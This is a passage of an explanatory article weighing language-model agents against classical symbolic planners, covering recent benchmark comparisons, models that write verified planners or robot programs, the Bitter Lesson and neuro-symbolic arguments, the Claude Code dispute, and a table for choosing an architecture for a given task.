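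Results varied widely between domains, which the totals don't show. The model did best where the same pattern of actions solves every problem, as in Spanner, where a worker collects spanners along a path and then tightens nuts at the end. It fell well behind in Rovers and in Sokoban, where one wrong push can trap a box for good. Overall, the two approaches were about level when the best system was chosen for each domain, with the three classical planners solving 253 problems and the language models 247.

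This comparison also tests only part of the split, because someone had already chosen the predicates, described the starting state and written the rules. The language model replaced only the planner, and a symbolic program still checked its work. The result could be a reason to replace the executor, but it doesn't show that an agent can work without symbols.

### What the planner still offers

The classical planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically took seconds on problems they could solve. DeepSeek-R1, one of the weaker language models in the test, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues say the energy and time required differ by orders of magnitude, and they call this difference decisive for practical planning.

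As in LLM-Modulo, a checker can reject bad plans but can't supply good ones, and a model's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. In *Position*, which calls for more rigorous research on planning, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) consider the objection that guarantees hardly matter if the model can try again. They accept this when valid plans are common or resemble ones the model has seen, but the number of attempts can grow enormously when valid plans are rare.

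If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts is 1/p. Suppose a model gets each step of a plan right 95% of the time, independently. A 100-step plan is then fully valid with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, and the model needs about 169 attempts on average. At 99% per step, it needs fewer than three, so a slightly better model can make retrying practical.

Models released in 2026 still had trouble with long chains of reasoning. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested whether eight models could tell if a statement followed from a list of rules and facts. The rules contain no exceptions or loops, and each predicate has only one rule, so there are no wrong branches to explore. The difficulty comes from the length of the program and the number of rules in a chain, which goes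 up to 22.

With chains longer than ten rules, most models' accuracy approached the 50% expected from guessing, and even GPT-5.5 fell to 67% with chains of 20. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of 100 provable statements. A Prolog interpreter answers the largest questions in half a second. The models' explanations were also unreliable. On the longest chains, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements but identified the missing fact for only 34 of them.

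These results seem to conflict with the ability of language models to write valid plans of several hundred steps. One likely reason for the difference is that many plans reach the same goal, and a model can often follow a recipe, such as putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. In the Prolog test, every fact matters and there is one right answer. The models also had no interpreter and could write at most 64,000 to 82,000 tokens. Newer models will probably do better, but there is little reason to make any model trace such a chain itself when it could run the program.

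### Using the model to build the executor

Developers can have a model write the planner instead of choosing between the two. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach. If the model writes a program for a whole family of tasks, people can test the program once and then run it with little compute, whereas a model that plans each task directly has to start again with the next one.

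The paper describes three kinds of program a model can write, each with a weakness. The model can write the parts of a search program, but someone usually has to decide which features of the world a state should record. It can write PDDL for an existing planner, but basic PDDL handles a request like "pay all my friends" badly when the agent doesn't yet know who they are. It can also write a complete policy, a program that decides what to do at each step. A policy can look things up as it acts, which suits realistic agents, but it may rest on a strategy that fails on some tasks.

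In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote heuristics for optimal planning, where the planner has to find the shortest plan. The standard search method, A*, is guaranteed to find it if the heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore also had to prove that its heuristics met this condition, and the proof-checking language Lean verified the proofs.

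The proof assumes that the estimate h is zero at the goal and that, for every action a leading from state s to state s′, h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′), where c(a) is the action's cost. No action can then lower the estimate by more than its cost. Since the estimate must fall to zero by the end of any plan, it can't exceed the plan's total cost at the start.

One of the heuristics estimates the number of actions a lift still needs by counting two for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger already aboard, and one for each floor the lift still has to visit. Suppose one person is waiting on floor 3 and another on floor 5, a third is aboard, all three want to go to floor 1, and the lift is on floor 2. The estimate is 2 × 2 + 1 + 3 = 8, which is the length of the shortest plan.

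With these heuristics, the planner solved 281 of 900 competition problems, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. In three new domains, it solved 67 of 270, compared with Scorpion's 51. The planner made no model calls while solving problems. Each proof also comes with explicit assumptions about the problem, which a program checks first. These checks found a mistake in the competition's files, which marked a tile as free when a robot was on it.

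Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, gave coding agents more freedom. Each agent received a description of a robot task, access to a simulator and a $20 budget, and had to write a program that would work on unseen versions of the task. It received no predicates, rules or motor skills. On the 16 tasks for which experts had already built planners, these were the results:

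| Source of the robot's decisions | Average success |
|---|---|
| Program written by GPT-6 Astra | 95% |
| Program written by Opus 5 | 82% |
| Program written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% |
| Planner with hand-written predicates, rules and skills | 47% |

The programs were also faster. On the tasks where the number of objects varied, GPT-6 Astra's programs needed half a second of computing time per attempt, compared with 29 seconds for the planners.

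This result counts against hand-written action models, particularly where success depends on shapes, friction and contact. It doesn't support end-to-end models either, because the finished programs don't use a neural model. They receive the exact position of every object, so the experiment doesn't test perception. Some programs also used the wrong rule. In a task that requires sorting cubes into bins, several programs assigned each cube by its place in the list, which worked with four cubes but failed every time with twenty.

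Jendrik Seipp, who worked on both Corrêa's comparison and *LeanPlan*, titled a talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) "LLMs don't even need to plan — they can build planners". The two papers support this claim well when the same kind of problem recurs. ABCAgent's large savings on recurring tasks and losses on one-off web tasks suggest that the case is much weaker for one-off problems.

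### The argument from scale

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton made a general argument against building human knowledge into AI. Researchers had repeatedly written their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but as computers became cheaper, general methods that could use more computation overtook those programs. In chess, deep search beat programs designed around human knowledge of the game, and in speech recognition, statistical learning beat programs that relied on hand-written knowledge about words and sounds.

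On this view, a list of kitchen predicates helps only in the short term. An engineer can spend months writing rules for fridges and drawers, only for the next vision-language-action model to do better without them. The rapid rise from GPT-3.5's zero to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 fits this pattern, as does the defeat of the hand-built robot planners.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton named two methods that keep improving with more computation, learning and search. A planner is a search program, so his argument counts more against hand-written predicates and rules than against the executor. *LeanPlan* fits this argument because it keeps the search and has a model write the knowledge that experts used to supply.

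Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that scaling is not enough. Neural networks give probabilities, so they can break rules that must always hold. They also need a lot of data, have trouble absorbing expert knowledge, and perform worse when conditions differ from training. Belle and Marcus conclude that hybrid systems are likely necessary for progress, though not sufficient.

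Part of their evidence is out of date. They cite 2022 planning studies and suggest that language models struggle with slight variations on familiar problems. Because logical reasoning should still work when the symbols change, they infer that a separate solver is unavoidable. The scrambled planning problems test this kind of change. GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152 on them, which supports their view, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 245 to 231.

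The argument about guarantees is stronger. A model that obeys a safety rule 99.9% of the time will still break it about once in a thousand tries, and a higher benchmark score doesn't prove that it will always obey. With a symbolic executor, we can prove that the executor's own steps follow the rule. Scaling may also help the split, since better models make fewer perception and translation errors.

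### The dispute over Claude Code

In April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leaked, Marcus declared in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the agent vindicated neurosymbolic AI. He pointed to a central file of 3,167 lines, with 486 branch points and conditions nested 12 levels deep, and called it classical symbolic AI. He argued that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

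An obvious objection is that ordinary software around a model proves little, since almost every large program has hundreds of branches and counting them doesn't show what they contribute to the agent's reasoning. A reader who agreed with Marcus commented that GPT-3 already had simple text filters around it. If so, the mere presence of symbolic code can't explain why Claude Code is better than earlier products.

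Marcus's stronger point is that calling code hands an important part of the work to a symbolic system. A coding agent that runs a test gets an exact result that the model couldn't reliably predict. Whether this makes the agent neurosymbolic depends partly on the definition. In a footnote, Belle and Marcus leave open whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a logic solver.

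Changing the model and the software separately could show how much each contributes. The robot-programming tests come close to such an experiment, and neither scaling nor symbolic software alone explains their results. Within the same coding tool, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra raised success from 56% to 95%, although the newer model also had a higher reasoning setting. The software mattered too. Across all 28 tasks in that study, Opus 5 averaged 84% when it could read the simulator's code and run its own tests, but 28% when it had the same code, received only fixed feedback, and had its reasoning mode off.

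Claude Code is weak evidence for separating perception from execution, even if Marcus is right about hybrids. Its model reads the user's request and the files directly and decides what to do next, so Claude Code belongs with agents that use symbolic tools.

### Deciding for a particular task

The success rate of a strict split is roughly g × c × x, where g is how often the agent gets every relevant fact and goal condition right, c is how often the rules can handle the task, and x is how often the robot carries out the plan successfully. If these are 90%, 95% and 97%, the system will succeed about 83% of the time. A better planner can't raise that by much, so a team should estimate g before investing in the rest. Fifty labelled scenes from the real setting would give a rough estimate.

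The team also needs a fair estimate of how well an end-to-end model would do. π0 had to infer the rules of its puzzle, and the direct Qwen models in Albinhassan and colleagues' tests ran with their reasoning mode off. For a fair comparison, the direct model should be current and have the same information, retries and feedback as the split. *Position* recommends testing on newly generated problems, reporting all the time and model calls used, and measuring each stage separately.

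A gap in coverage can make a planner fail on whole categories of tasks. In household tests by *EvoPlan* (2026), Fast Downward solved all 59 tasks whose goals used predicates from its rules. It solved none of the 75 that required something hot, clean or cool, because its rules lacked those predicates. EvoPlan's own planner, which uses a language model, solved 98.5% of the tasks. A team can estimate c by collecting a few hundred real requests and counting how many fit the vocabulary.

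A program can quickly pay for itself if it is used repeatedly. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write planners at an average cost of $1.82 per domain, and the planners took about half a second per problem. If a direct model call cost ten cents, such a planner would pay for itself after 19 problems. But those domains already had PDDL files. When people have to write and maintain the rules, their time usually costs far more than the model calls.

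| Factor | Favours the split | Favours an end-to-end model | A relevant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Many steps that depend on one another, or choices that can't be undone | A few steps, or a routine the model already knows | Four-block Hanoi: 78% with a planner, 0% without (Duggan and colleagues) |
| Stable rules | Someone can state the rules, and they seldom change | The rules change often, or depend on physics that is hard to describe | Hand-built robot planners: 47%; programs by GPT-6 Astra: 95% (Merler and colleagues) |
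| Repeated use | The same kind of task comes up hundreds of times | Most tasks are one-offs | A reusable planner for $1.82 per domain (Murray and colleagues) |
| Cost of error | A forbidden action would do serious harm, or someone needs a proof | People can easily notice and undo mistakes | Machine-checked proofs for 13 domains (Pereira and colleagues) |
| Open-endedness | Requests fit a fixed vocabulary | Requests often involve something new | 59 of 59 tasks solved inside the vocabulary, 0 of 75 outside it (*EvoPlan*) |
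| Quality of perception | The relevant facts are visible and clear-cut | Facts are vague, hidden or easy to misjudge | Household tasks in *ViPlan*: 5% with a planner, 34% without, for open models |

Poor perception can outweigh every other factor. When mistakes would do serious harm, the split may be the better choice even if it completes fewer tasks, provided that the agent can stop and ask for help.

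For the apple errand in an ordinary home, most of the table favours leaving a model in charge. The kitchen is cluttered, the next request could be anything, and a warm apple does no harm. A few fixed rules could still block dangerous actions, such as turning on the stove when nobody is home. The split is the better choice in a catering kitchen that chills hundreds of labelled trays a day, where every tray is in a known place and there is a legal limit on temperature.
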